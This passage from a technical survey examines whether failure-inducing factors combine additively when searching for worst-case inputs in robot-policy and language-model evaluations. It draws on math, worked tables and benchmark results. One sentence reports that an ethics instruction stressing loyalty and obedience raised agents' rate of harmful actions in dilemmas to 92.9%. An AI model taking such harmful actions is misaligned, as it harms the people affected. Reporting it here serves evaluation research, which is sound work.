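| Instruction (x₃) | 20 | 40 | 20 |

All three averages are higher at level 1, so the predicted worst case is 111, with a predicted failure rate of 30 + 2.5 + 7.5 + 10 = 50%. The true rate there is 35%. The evaluator has already run the true worst case, 011, which has a failure rate of 45%. A confirmation run at 111 would show the error, and the evaluator would then report 011.

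Running the other four configurations would have led to a worse outcome. Their rates are 15%, 40%, 30% and 35%, and the averages then predict that 110 is the worst case, with a rate of 45%. Its true rate is 30%, so after a confirmation run the evaluator would report 40%, the highest rate measured, and miss the worst case. Running all eight configurations corrects the overestimate of the instruction's effect, but the averages still predict that 111 is the worst case.

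The next table replaces the −30 with other values, labeled c. The additive model's choice is the same whether the evaluator averages over the first four runs or all eight.

| c | Effect of dim light, usual camera | Effect of dim light, shifted camera | Interaction's share of variance | True worst case | Additive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20 | +20 | 0% | 111 (65%) | 111 (65%) |
| −10 | +20 | +10 | 3% | 111 (55%) | 111 (55%) |
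| −30 | +20 | −10 | 45% | 011 (45%) | 111 (35%) |
| −50 | +20 | −30 | 89% | 011 (45%) | 011 (45%) |

With c = −10, the interaction changes only the size of the lighting effect. Once c falls below −20, dim light lowers the failure rate at the shifted camera position. It still raises the average failure rate until c reaches −40, so the additive model wrongly selects dim light in this range. Beyond −40, dim light also lowers the average, and the model correctly selects bright light. Kim and colleagues' condition holds here even when the interaction accounts for 89% of the variance, although they describe it as allowing mild interactions.

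A positive interaction can cause a different error. With c = +30, every factor is always worse at level 1, so the marginal-conditional requirement holds and the worst case is 111, at 95%. But the four runs give 10%, 45%, 35% and 90%. The instruction averages 50% at level 0 and 40% at level 1, so the evaluator chooses 110, which scores 90%. The requirement concerns the true marginal means, but four runs are too few to separate the instruction's effect from the interaction, an error that more runs would fix.

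Other fields also distinguish interactions by whether they reverse an effect. In clinical trials, according to *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, a quantitative interaction changes how much a treatment helps, while a qualitative one makes it useless or harmful for some patients. The breast cancer drug tamoxifen shows a quantitative interaction, because it helps patients whether or not their tumours have oestrogen receptors, but helps more if they do. Psychologists call interactions that don't reverse an effect "noncrossover". *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* warns that these may disappear on a different measurement scale.

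In genetics, sign epistasis means that one mutation reverses the sign of another's effect, and reciprocal sign epistasis means that each does this to the other. *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* (Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova, 2022) describes the reciprocal form as necessary, but not sufficient, for a landscape to have several peaks. The robot with c = −50 has a landscape with several peaks. An evaluator who starts at 101, which fails 35% of the time, and changes one factor at a time finds nothing worse and stops, although 011 fails 45% of the time. In this case the averages do better than a step-by-step search.

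### A guarantee from the largest error

A surrogate that is accurate everywhere can't choose badly, whatever interactions f contains. Suppose its prediction f̂ is within ε of f at every configuration. Let x̂ be the configuration with the highest prediction and x* the true worst case. Then

f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − ε ≥ f̂(x*) − ε ≥ f(x*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the surrogate's predictions are within ε of the true scores, and the middle step holds because x̂ has the highest prediction. The true score of x̂ is therefore within 2ε of the worst case. If the worst case scores more than 2ε above every other configuration, x̂ is the worst case. The highest predicted score is within ε of the true maximum, so the surrogate may estimate the worst-case score more accurately than it locates the worst-case configuration.

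In the example with c = −30, an additive surrogate fitted to all eight configurations is off by 7.5 points at each of them. This guarantees a loss of at most 15 points, and the actual loss is 10. The surrogate fitted to four runs is exact at those four but off by 15 points at the rest, which guarantees only a loss of at most 30 points.

The error grew because the evaluator had to estimate the additive part from a few runs that also contained the interaction. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) bounds this growth. If some linear model with p unknowns is within ε of f everywhere, a least-squares fit to suitably chosen, noise-free runs is within ε(1 + √(2p)) of f everywhere. For an orthogonal array, the same argument gives a tighter bound of ε(1 + √p). Five five-level factors have 21 unknowns, so a surrogate fitted to a 25-run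 array is within about 5.6ε of f, and the input it predicts to be worst is within about 11.2ε of the true worst case. If f is within 2 percentage points of an additive model everywhere, that gap is at most about 22 points.

The average error doesn't grow in this way. Lattimore and colleagues note that with enough random runs, the mean squared error approaches order ε², with no factor of p. An evaluator who checks the surrogate on randomly chosen configurations measures the average error, but the guarantee depends on the largest error.

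### A high share of variance with the wrong worst case

Sobol' indices are averages too, so they can't rule out one large error. For example, if ten yes/no factors each add 0.2 to the badness score when on, the scores run from 0 to 2. Adding 2 to the score of a single configuration with exactly five factors on raises it to 3, making it the worst of the 1,024. The additive surrogate's predicted worst case is still the configuration with all ten factors on, which scores 2.

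The ten main effects contribute 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 to the variance. The jump contributes about 2²/1,024 = 0.004, since it occurs in only one configuration. The additive part therefore holds about 96% of the variance, yet the additive choice misses a third of the maximum score. (Twenty-five random runs would include the worst configuration only 2.4% of the time, so reporting the worst tested input wouldn't solve the problem either.)

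A variance share does limit the largest error, but the limit is usually too loose to help. If an additive surrogate explains a share R² of the variance over N equally weighted configurations, its squared errors add up to N(1 − R²)Var(f). In the extreme case, all of this comes from one configuration, so the largest error can be as high as

√(N(1 − R²)) × the standard deviation of f.

With 3,125 configurations and an additive model whose R² is 99%, one configuration could score up to 5.6 standard deviations above its prediction. Lowering that limit to half a standard deviation would require an R² of 99.992%. The limit also rises as the evaluator adds factors, because the number of configurations grows.

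Theorists have found the same gap in functions that are easy to learn on average, not just in artificial cases like a single odd configuration. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, studied coverage functions, which score a set of items by how much they cover together, counting overlaps once. A model can closely predict the scores of most sets from a moderate number of random samples, but no method can use such samples to guarantee finding a set with even a fixed fraction of the highest score. In their construction, small sampled sets look the same whether they contain valuable items or worthless ones, and large sampled sets contain other items that hide the difference. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, conclude that a model needs to be accurate only on the inputs that the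 search for the optimum will reach.

This negative result does not apply to additive functions. In effect, Balkanski and colleagues use marginal means to find the best set of a given size, treating each item as a factor with two levels, in or out, and keeping the items with the largest effects. They also cover functions in which each item adds less when others are present but never lowers the score. If every item always keeps at least a share 1 − c of the effect it has alone, the chosen set scores nearly (1 − c)² of the maximum. For example, if every item keeps at least 80% of its effect, the set scores nearly 64% of the maximum.

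This guarantee matters to an evaluator who wants the worst combination of, say, three changes out of ten. Without a limit on the number of changes, no calculation is needed, because switching on all ten gives the highest score.

### Failures that need several conditions at once

Suppose a system fails only when k yes/no factors are all on, and never otherwise. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, use the term "emergent failure" for a robot that copes with each of several changes alone but fails when they occur together. A trigger of this kind meets the marginal-conditional requirement, since switching a factor on never lowers the score. Every main effect points the right way, but the effects are tiny. The average score is 2^(−(k−1)) with a given factor on and zero with it off, so each main effect is ±2^(−k). The main effects together contribute k/4^k to a total variance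 of 2^(−k)(1 − 2^(−k)), which is a share of

k / (2^k − 1).

| Factors in the trigger | Main effects' share of variance | Chance that 25 random runs contain it | Chance that 100 random runs contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 43% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 16% | 55% | 96% |
| 10 | 1% | 2% | 9% |

When a trigger is the only thing that affects the score, an additive surrogate can't improve on the worst tested input. If no run contains the trigger, every score is zero and the averages give no information about the trigger. If a run does contain it, the evaluator has already found the worst case.

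The surrogate can help if the factors also have ordinary effects that point towards the trigger. If the jump of 2 in the example with ten factors of 0.2 each is moved from the middle configuration to the one with all ten factors on, the ordinary effects lead the surrogate to that configuration even if no run has come near it. The surrogate predicts a score of about 2, and the confirmation run returns 4. The jump adds little variance in either place, but the surrogate misses it when it is at the middle configuration.

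Software engineers have studied how many factors it takes to trigger a real fault, through work on combinatorial testing, which aims to cover every small combination of settings with few tests. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) cites earlier analyses of fault reports in which tests covering all pairs of settings could detect over 70% of faults, and tests covering all triples about 90%. Another study found that tests covering all combinations of six settings could detect nearly all faults. According to *TestifAI* (2026), researchers have applied the same method to deep learning, on the assumption that most failures involve only a few changes. The evidence from ordinary software makes that assumption plausible for the code around a model, but a neural network has no lines of code whose conditions limit how many factors a trigger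 can involve.

The 25-run orthogonal array for five factors with five levels each always reveals a trigger that needs specific levels of two factors. If the trigger needs specific levels of three factors, the array has a 20% chance of revealing it, because it covers 25 of the 125 possible combinations of those factors' levels.

### Failures that depend on a mismatch

An agent might fail whenever its instructions and the document it reads are in different languages. If each can be English or French, the average failure rate is the same for both instruction languages and for both document languages. This is an exclusive-or pattern, in which the main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all the variance. An additive surrogate therefore has no basis for choosing either language, and its choice depends on noise in the scores.

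With few runs, the surrogate may also attribute failures to the wrong factor. Suppose the agent's instructions can also be long or short, which doesn't affect whether it fails, and the evaluator runs 000, 011, 101 and 110, with length as the third factor. The agent fails at 011 and 101, where the languages differ, but these are also the only two runs with long instructions. The averages show no effect of language and a large effect of length, and the additive surrogate fits all four results perfectly. It predicts certain failure for every configuration with long instructions, so depending on how ties are broken, the configuration selected as the worst case may be one in which the languages match and the agent never fails.

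Choosing the worst tested input is a strong baseline here, because half of all configurations fail. Five random runs include at least one failure 97% of the time. Mismatches become more common as the number of levels grows. If a system instead failed only when two 25-level factors matched, the main effects would still be zero, but only one configuration in 25 would fail.

### Thresholds, floors and ceilings

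The way an evaluation scores results can turn additive effects into an interaction. Suppose dim light adds 2 cm to the error in a gripper's position, a shifted camera adds another 2 cm, and the grasp fails if the error exceeds 3 cm. The error is 0 cm with neither change, 2 cm with either one alone, and 4 cm with both, so the effects are additive. If the evaluation records only failure (1) or success (0), the same four runs score 0, 0, 0 and 1, because failure requires both changes. An additive model fitted to the first three runs predicts the fourth correctly if it uses the errors in centimetres, but wrongly predicts a successful grasp if it uses the pass/fail scores.

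The threshold's position affects how much it distorts the effects. Suppose a system fails when at least m of ten yes/no conditions hold. The main effects account for 64% of the variance if m is 6, 24% if m is 8 and 1% if m is 10. In all three cases, the configuration with every condition on is among the worst, and an evaluator who knew the exact marginal means would find it. But a high threshold makes failures rare, so the evaluator needs more runs to detect differences between the means.

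Floor and ceiling effects hide differences at the ends of a scale. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, attribute them to measurement scales so hard or so easy that many people get the lowest or highest possible score. Robot benchmarks can have the same problem. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot policies under a range of changed conditions. Nine succeeded on 65% to 97% of attempts under normal conditions but on 0.0% under one change to how the robot executes its actions. Their success rate can't fall any further, so tests that add a second change would show no effect from it.

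An upper limit on the score can make additive effects look like an interaction. If a robot fails 10% of the time under normal conditions, 70% in dim light and 60% with a shifted camera, an additive model predicts 120% for the combination. The true rate can't exceed 100%, so the interaction on this scale must be −20 points or lower. The model may still identify the worst case correctly, since the combination may still have the highest failure rate. But if several configurations fail every time, the failure rate can't show which of them has the most dangerous failures.

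Mild tests can conceal an interaction when the failure rate is at its floor. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* explains that interactions between pairs of drugs show up mainly at intermediate doses, because neither drug works at the lowest doses and each kills nearly all the cells by itself at the highest. A logit transformation, which stretches both ends of a percentage scale, corrects this only partly. An evaluator who tries only slight changes in lighting and camera position may likewise see no failures and wrongly conclude that the two don't interact.

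Sometimes when two conditions are combined, only the harder one affects the result. Suppose a robot fails 10% of the time under normal conditions, 50% in dim light, 40% with a shifted camera and 50% with both. The marginal means correctly identify the combination as a worst case, tied with dim light alone. But an additive surrogate fitted to the other three configurations predicts a failure rate of 50 + 40 − 10 = 80% for the combination, which is 30 points too high.

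Balkanski and colleagues prove that samples are enough to find the maximum of such functions even when the samples are not enough to learn the functions everywhere. When the strongest factor is present, it hides the effects of the weaker ones, but the evaluator doesn't need to know those effects to find the maximum.

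## Whether factor effects add up in tests of robot policies

Five studies have changed several conditions at once in tests of robot policies. They disagree about whether the effects add up, partly because they define "adding up" differently. All five report success rates or task scores, so the worst case is the one with the lowest value.

### Three rules for two changes at once

Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time under normal conditions, 60% in dim light and 70% with a shifted camera. Researchers have compared the success rate under both changes with three different predictions:

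| Rule | Calculation | Predicted success with both changes |
|---|---|---|
| The losses add | 60 + 70 − 90 | 40% |
| The surviving shares multiply | 60 × 70 / 90 | 47% |
| Only the harder change matters | the lower of 60 and 70 | 60% |

An additive surrogate that predicts success rates directly uses the additive rule. The multiplication rule is additive on the logarithm of the success rate. Under the harder-factor rule, a shifted camera lowers the success rate by 20 points in bright light but has no effect in dim light, so the effects do not add up.

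Under all three rules, the combination is the worst of the four conditions or ties with dim light alone. Dim light alone becomes the worst case only if the robot succeeds more than 60% of the time with both changes. If the combination scores below each single change, and each single change scores below normal, then choosing the setting of each factor with the lowest average score always selects the combination. A study can therefore reject additivity while its data still support using an additive surrogate to find the worst case.

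### Pairs that are no harder than their harder factor

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, concluded that most pairs of changes do not compound. They trained policies on three simulated tasks: placing a block, moving a block between bins and opening a door. They then tested the policies with new values of seven factors, including lighting, table texture, camera position and distractor objects. For each of the 21 pairs, they calculated

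(P_AB − min(P_A, P_B)) / min(P_A, P_B),

where P_A and P_B are the success rates with one factor changed and P_AB is the rate with both changed. A value of zero means that the pair is exactly as hard as its harder factor. For 16 of the 21 pairs, the value was between −6% and 6%.

This result supports the harder-factor rule but isn't always evidence against additivity. If the success rate is 50% with the harder factor alone and the easier one lowers it by only 3 points, the additive rule predicts 47%, which is just 6% lower in relative terms. Pairs in which one factor does little harm therefore can't be used to tell the two rules apart.

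Their tests on a real robot have the same problem. The robot had to pick up objects named in an instruction. It succeeded in 91.7% of trials when the setup was unchanged, and a new table texture lowered this to 52.8%.

| Added to the new table texture | Success with this change alone | Both, measured | Both, if losses add | Both, if only the harder matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 88.9% | 55.6% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
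| New distractor objects | 80.6% | 50.0% | 41.7% | 52.8% |

The measured rates are closer to what the harder-factor rule predicts. But Xie and colleagues ran only 12 trials for each new setting, or 36 in total across the three table textures. With 36 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, so these results fit either rule.

If the harder-factor rule held exactly, an evaluator wouldn't need to test combinations, because the worst single change would produce the worst-case score and every combination that included it would score the same.

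Two of the 21 pairs broke the rule in a way that changes which condition is worst. Policies did better with new distractors plus new lighting, or new distractors plus new object textures, than with only the harder of the two changes. For these pairs, an evaluator who assumed that adding changes always lowers performance would report the wrong condition as the worst.

### A complete grid on a real robot

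Liao and colleagues describe the effects of several factors as additive. Their 2,331 real trials covered three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They had fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations with the table at 1 or 3 inches, the camera at the back or right, and the objects in two of the table's four quarters. The tests added a table height of 2 inches, a camera position between the other two, and the remaining two quarters of the table. When the camera position and table height were both unfamiliar, the average score fell by roughly the sum of the drops measured when only one was unfamiliar.

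That comparison uses averages over many configurations, so interactions that differ from one object position to another can cancel out. It also groups levels into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Average scores that Liao and colleagues give for half of the table in the pot task, where 6 is a full success, show a strong interaction between familiar levels:

| | Back camera | Right camera | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
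| Table at 3 inches | 4.06 | 3.83 | 3.95 |
| Table at 1 inch | 3.43 | 1.00 | 2.22 |
| Average | 3.75 | 2.42 | 3.08 |

Lowering the table reduces the average score by 0.63 points with the back camera and by 2.83 with the right camera. An additive surrogate fitted to the three better conditions would predict 3.43 + 3.83 − 4.06 = 3.20 for the fourth, which averages 1.00. The interaction accounts for about 20% of the variance among the four averages. Even so, choosing the level with the lower average for each factor gives the low table and the right camera, which is the worst combination.

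Liao and colleagues mainly studied active testing, which uses a surrogate to choose each new trial. They compared a Gaussian process, a neural network that predicts a mixture of outcomes, and an ensemble of four neural networks. None was additive, since the Gaussian process used an ordinary kernel and the networks could represent any interaction. They used several acquisition functions to find trials that would reduce the surrogate's uncertainty. The best overall pairing was the ensemble with a rule that favours configurations on which the networks' predictions differ.

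The saving of 20 to 40 trials out of 100 is measured by the surrogate's root-mean-square error over the whole grid. On a measure that also rewards realistic uncertainty estimates, active testing needed 50 to 65 fewer trials than random testing. Both methods fitted a surrogate to their trials, so both savings come from choosing trials better, not from using a surrogate.

A follow-up experiment on the cup task comes closer to a search for bad configurations. Liao and colleagues used the surrogate to select configurations with low predicted scores and little uncertainty, whether or not the robot had tried them. Their true average score was 0.23 out of 3, compared with 0.50 for the failures that the active tests had encountered. This doesn't show that an additive surrogate would have done as well, because the one used here could represent interactions.

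### Fifteen pairs of shifts in simulation

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, reached the opposite conclusion, that robustness cannot be broken down into separate factors. They tested one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tabletop tasks. They changed the camera, the robot's starting pose, lighting, background, object layout and image noise, each alone and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials per condition. They left out changes to the instruction because the policy partly ignored instructions. On one group of tasks, it did about as well without any.

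Their measure, the compositionality gap, is a covariance between the two shifts among successful trials. If s₀₀ is the success rate under normal conditions, s₁₀ and s₀₁ are the rates with one shift and s₁₁ is the rate with both, the gap simplifies to

Δ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)².

The gap is zero exactly when s₁₁ = s₁₀s₀₁ / s₀₀, so it tests the multiplication rule. Fei and colleagues found a negative gap for all 15 pairs, statistically significant at the 5% level for 12 of them.

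The additive rule gives a different result. The table compares six of the pairs with all three rules. It uses a normal success rate of 97.1%, which the policy scored in the study's main test without any shift.

| Pair | Measured | Losses add | Shares multiply | Only the harder matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and starting pose | 19.1% | −0.7% | 23.1% | 39.1% |
| Starting pose and noise | 22.2% | 13.5% | 28.8% | 39.1% |
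| Starting pose and layout | 24.4% | 13.8% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| Background and camera | 37.7% | 46.0% | 50.6% | 57.3% |
| Background and noise | 51.1% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Background and lighting | 67.1% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 82.1% |

Over all 15 pairs, the additive rule is off by 5.8 points on average and the multiplication rule by 6.6. The gaps from the multiplication rule are consistently negative, which shows that the surviving shares don't multiply. The additive rule's errors have no consistent direction, as the policy did worse than predicted on seven pairs and better on eight. The largest additive error, about 20 points, is for camera and starting pose, where the separate losses add up to more than 97.1 points, so the prediction falls below zero.

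The harder-factor rule fails for every pair. The success rate under both shifts was 18% to 51% lower than under the harder shift alone, whereas most pairs in the study by Xie and colleagues stayed within 6%. The two studies used different policies and different sizes of shift, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

The additive rule works well for finding the worst pair in this data. The camera and starting-pose shifts, the two most harmful on their own, also form the most harmful pair. The rule ranks the five worst pairs correctly, even though its predicted success rates are up to 20 points too low. Each shift lowered the success rate both alone and alongside any one other shift, so no pair contains an order-changing interaction. Fei and colleagues did not test three or more shifts together in this experiment, so the result doesn't extend to the combination of all six.

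### Combinations that collapse

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports much larger departures from additivity. It has 22 shifts in place before the robot starts and 20 that occur while the robot is working, such as an object moving or a camera failing. It tests five policies on eight tasks under 20 combinations of two or three shifts. Its measure, the weakest-single gap, is the success rate under a combination minus the lowest success rate under any one of that combination's shifts alone.

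Three of the combinations reduced all five policies to success rates between 9.2% and 12.9%, although each shift alone had left success rates of at least 69.6%. All three combinations included a change to the size and position of a container's opening. The table shows the results when the objects also had a new colour.

| Policy | New opening | New colour | Both, if losses add | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
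| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 94.2% | 66.7% | 12.5% |
| π0.5 | 70.0% | 92.5% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Cosmos Policy | 87.5% | 99.2% | 89.2% | 12.9% |

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that a negative weakest-single gap doesn't by itself prove an interaction. If one shift makes the robot fail on some trials and another makes it fail on different trials, the robot can fail on both sets when the shifts are combined. Its success rate then falls below the rate under either shift alone because the separate failures accumulate.

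But accumulation can't explain these three collapses. OpenVLA-OFT failed 30.4% of the time with the new opening and 5.8% with the new colour. Even if the two shifts caused failures in entirely different trials, the failures would add up to 36.2%, leaving a success rate of 63.8%. The measured success rate was 12.5%, so at least 51 percentage points of the failures came from combining the shifts.

However, the cause may be the test rather than the policies. Five different policies all scored near 12.5%, which is exactly one task in eight, as would be expected if the combined shifts made the other seven tasks impossible. Impossible tasks could also explain why no combination of any kind scored above 87.1%, just under seven tasks in eight, even when Cosmos Policy scored over 96% with each part alone. The benchmark's reviewers checked 1,648 task instances, but only with the 42 shifts applied one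 at a time. Separate results for each task would show whether whole tasks had become impossible.

If the collapse is real, an additive surrogate could miss the worst case. Cosmos Policy did slightly better with the new colour (99.2%) than under normal conditions (97.5%), so a surrogate fitted only to single shifts would predict that the new opening alone (87.5%) is the worst of the four conditions. The true worst is the combination of the two shifts (12.9%), which a balanced design would include.

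One pair of shifts did less harm together than one of them did alone. An object blocking the place where the robot had to put something reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 17.6%, and a sudden displacement of the robot's joints alone reduced it to 62.9%. With both, the success rate was 60.0%. The other four policies showed the same pattern, scoring 52 to 59 percentage points higher with both shifts than with the blocking object alone. This may be because the displacement changed when or whether the blocking object appeared, since both events depend on how far the robot has got with the task.

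For this pair, an additive surrogate fitted to single-shift tests would wrongly predict that the combination is the worst case. A confirmation run would correct the error, as with robot A. With data from all four conditions, the averages identify the blocking object without the displacement, which is the worst case for all five policies.

### The same starting states under single and combined shifts

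An average success rate can stay the same while the set of trials that fail changes. Sawada and Kasahara designed LIBERO-CTRL to detect this. They tested six policies with 0.68 million to 7.54 billion parameters. For each of LIBERO's 40 tasks, they chose ten starting states and paired each with one fixed setting of six shifts: camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, movement execution and instruction wording. This gave 400 matched configurations at each of three severities. A camera shift that only moved the camera sideways around the scene would be about 7, 14 or 28 degrees, depending on the severity.

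Every policy attempted each configuration seven times per severity, once with each shift alone and once with all six together. With tests under normal conditions, this came to 62,400 trials. Sawada and Kasahara then compared three success rates:

- S_indep is the product of the six single-shift success rates. It is the share of configurations that would succeed under every shift alone if the failures were independent.
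- S_conj is the share that actually succeeded under every shift alone.
- S_sim is the share that succeeded with all six shifts together.

The difference between the combined result and the independence prediction has two parts:

S_sim − S_indep = (S_conj − S_indep) + (S_sim − S_conj).

The first part measures whether different shifts cause failures on the same configurations. This part was positive at every severity for five of the six policies, so their failures overlapped more than independence predicts. The sixth policy, PredVLA, almost never succeeded with all six shifts, so its results could provide little evidence about combined effects.

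The second part, S_sim − S_conj, measures what changes when the shifts occur together. Some configurations pass every single-shift test but fail with all six shifts (emergent failures), while others fail under at least one shift alone but succeed with all six (compensated successes). The second part equals the rate of compensated successes minus the rate of emergent failures, so the two can cancel.

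| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Total outcomes changed | S_sim − S_conj (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75% | 8.75% | 18.5% | −1.0 |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | 29.0% | −4.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.5% | −7.0 |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.5% | −11.0 |

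In the first three rows, the difference between S_sim and S_conj is not statistically distinguishable from zero. UniVLA has the highest rate of changed outcomes among such cases, at 29.0%. The highest rate overall is 34.5%, for VLA-JEPA at medium severity, where S_sim and S_conj also differ clearly.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. VLA-JEPA and π0.5 choose their movements partly at random, so under identical conditions they can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose one shift gives a policy an 80% chance of success on every configuration, the other five have no effect, and the combination also gives 80%. Then 16% of configurations would be emergent failures and another 16% compensated successes, even though the shifts don't interact.

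Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests of the policies that act at random and found that the rates of each type of change moved by less than 3 points. Rates produced by chance would be reproducible too. It would be more useful to compare these rates with how often a configuration's outcome changes when the same test is repeated. The published results of individual trials should make this possible. The 29.0% for UniVLA and 27.25% for OpenVLA-OFT are firmer evidence, because these two policies do not choose their movements at random.

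In four of the five rows, the combined shifts were still more harmful on average than any single shift. S_conj counts only configurations that succeed under each shift alone, so no single-shift success rate can be lower than S_conj, and S_sim is below S_conj in those four rows. The experiment can't show whether some smaller group of shifts is worse still, since it tested only the six shifts alone and all six together.

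### Worst combinations and worst configurations

Single-shift results say much less about individual configurations. The published rates for VLA-JEPA at mild severity imply the following counts:

| | Succeeds with all six shifts | Fails with all six shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds under every shift alone | 313 | 39 |
| Fails under at least one shift alone | 35 | 13 |

Of the 48 configurations that failed under at least one shift alone, 27% also failed under all six combined. Of the 352 that passed every single-shift test, 11% failed under the combination. A single-shift failure therefore helps predict a combined failure, but 39 of the 52 combined failures occurred in configurations that had passed every single-shift test. Another 35 configurations failed under at least one shift alone but passed under all six, so the combination was not their worst case.

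An additive surrogate is therefore more reliable for finding which kinds of shift do the most damage together, averaged over many tasks and starting states, than for finding the single task and starting state that fails. Even when it chooses the right combination, its predicted average can be too high or too low. In the 15 pairs from Fei and colleagues, the surrogate correctly identified the worst pair but predicted a success rate 20 points too low. For the new opening with the new colour in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the additive rule's prediction was more than 50 points too high for all five policies.

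Most of these experiments also switched each kind of shift on or off as a whole. They show that camera shifts and new starting poses are harmful together, but not which camera position is worst or whether that depends on the starting pose. That detail is needed to find the worst configuration when factors have several levels. Of the five studies, only Liao and colleagues tested several levels of every factor in every combination the arm could reach. They did not fit an additive surrogate, but their results could be used to test whether one would find the lowest score.

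## Whether factor effects add up in tests of language models

The factors in a robot test are fairly easy to name because they are measurable quantities, like camera position and table height. Text has no natural coordinates, so an evaluator testing a language model has to choose which features of the input to treat as factors, such as the wording of a question, the stakes in a scenario or the errors that a tool returns, and then write text for every level of each one. The surrogate can search only combinations of these levels, so it can't find a bad prompt that differs from them in a way the evaluator didn't include.

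### Choosing factors and writing levels

The name of a level can also describe its content poorly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, tested how ethical instructions change agents' behavior in dilemmas. Their "virtue ethics" instruction, which told the agent to show loyalty, reliability and obedience, raised the rate of harmful actions from 70.3% to 92.9%. An instruction about honesty might have lowered it. The effect is specific to the text used, so an evaluator who wrote a different text for the same level could find a different worst case.

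Embeddings let an evaluator avoid choosing factors by hand. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and a surrogate can take these numbers as inputs. But the input with the highest predicted score may not correspond to any text, so the evaluator still has to search a fixed list of prompts. Features that a person can set directly, such as whether the prompt contains a colon, don't have this problem, though they may leave out whatever affects the model's behavior most.

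### An additive model of templates and questions

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, used both kinds of input in an additive surrogate called PromptEval. Their test has two factors. One is the prompt template, the fixed wording and formatting placed around a question, and the other is the question itself. PromptEval gives the probability of a correct answer to question j with template i as

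P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here θᵢ measures how well the template works and βⱼ measures how hard the question is. The two effects add up on the log-odds scale, and σ is the link function. If one template is one unit worse than another, switching to it lowers the model's chance of answering a question correctly from 90% to 77%, or from 50% to 27%. The simplest form, with a separate number for every template and question, is the Rasch model, which psychologists use to score exams.

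The method runs a small, balanced sample of template–question pairs and fits the model to the results. It then estimates each template's accuracy by averaging over all the questions, using the actual result where there is one and the predicted probability elsewhere. Sorting the estimates gives the quantiles of accuracy across templates. With 100 templates, the 5% quantile is the fifth-lowest accuracy. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest this quantile as a measure of the accuracy that users with no experience writing prompts would get.

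On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, the method accurately estimated performance quantiles across 100 templates using as many runs as two templates would take in full, or 2% of the complete grid. Even 200 runs per subject, or two questions per template, were enough for central quantiles such as the median. With so few questions per template, the estimate for each one depends almost entirely on results from the others.

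The better versions of PromptEval share information between templates by describing each template with embeddings or with hand-chosen features such as colons, dashes and line breaks. Embeddings worked well on all three benchmarks. The hand-chosen features worked on MMLU, where the templates had been built by varying such features, but did poorly on LMentry, a set of simple language tasks.

PromptEval is less informative about the worst template. Extreme quantiles needed more runs than the median. The main measure of error also compares the sorted list of estimated accuracies with the sorted list of true ones, so the method can score well by correctly estimating how bad the worst template is, even if it names the wrong one. In a separate test, Maia Polo and colleagues used the model to search for the best template, discarding weak candidates in rounds. The chosen templates were closer to the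 true best than those chosen by an earlier method. Reversing the sign of the score would turn this into a search for the worst template, but only among those in the pool.

The formula also implies that the same template is worst for every question. This may be roughly true within a single subject, but it fails across subjects. The 15 open models in the study, which included versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, had a typical gap of about 10 points between the best and worst templates in a subject. The gaps were much smaller when averaged over all subjects. The ranking of templates also varied from subject to subject. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the most consistent model scored 0.45. Some of this variation is noise, since a subject has only about 250 questions on average. Still, an evaluator who averaged over subjects could easily miss a template that works badly in one.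 The bad templates also differed from model to model, so the worst template for one model is a poor guess for another.

### Non-native-style English with typing errors

PromptEval treats a template as a single unit, so it can't show whether the effects of two changes to the same text add up. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*. They used software to rewrite benchmark questions in the style of beginners in English, with missing articles, altered word order and simpler syntax. The eight versions were based on typical errors of speakers of Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They also added typing errors at three rates to both the original and the rewritten questions. Four models answered the questions from six benchmarks under every condition.

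The table compares the loss from both changes together with the sum of the separate losses, averaged over models, styles and error rates.

| Benchmark | Task | Combined loss, compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam | 3.2 points smaller |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 1.0 point smaller |
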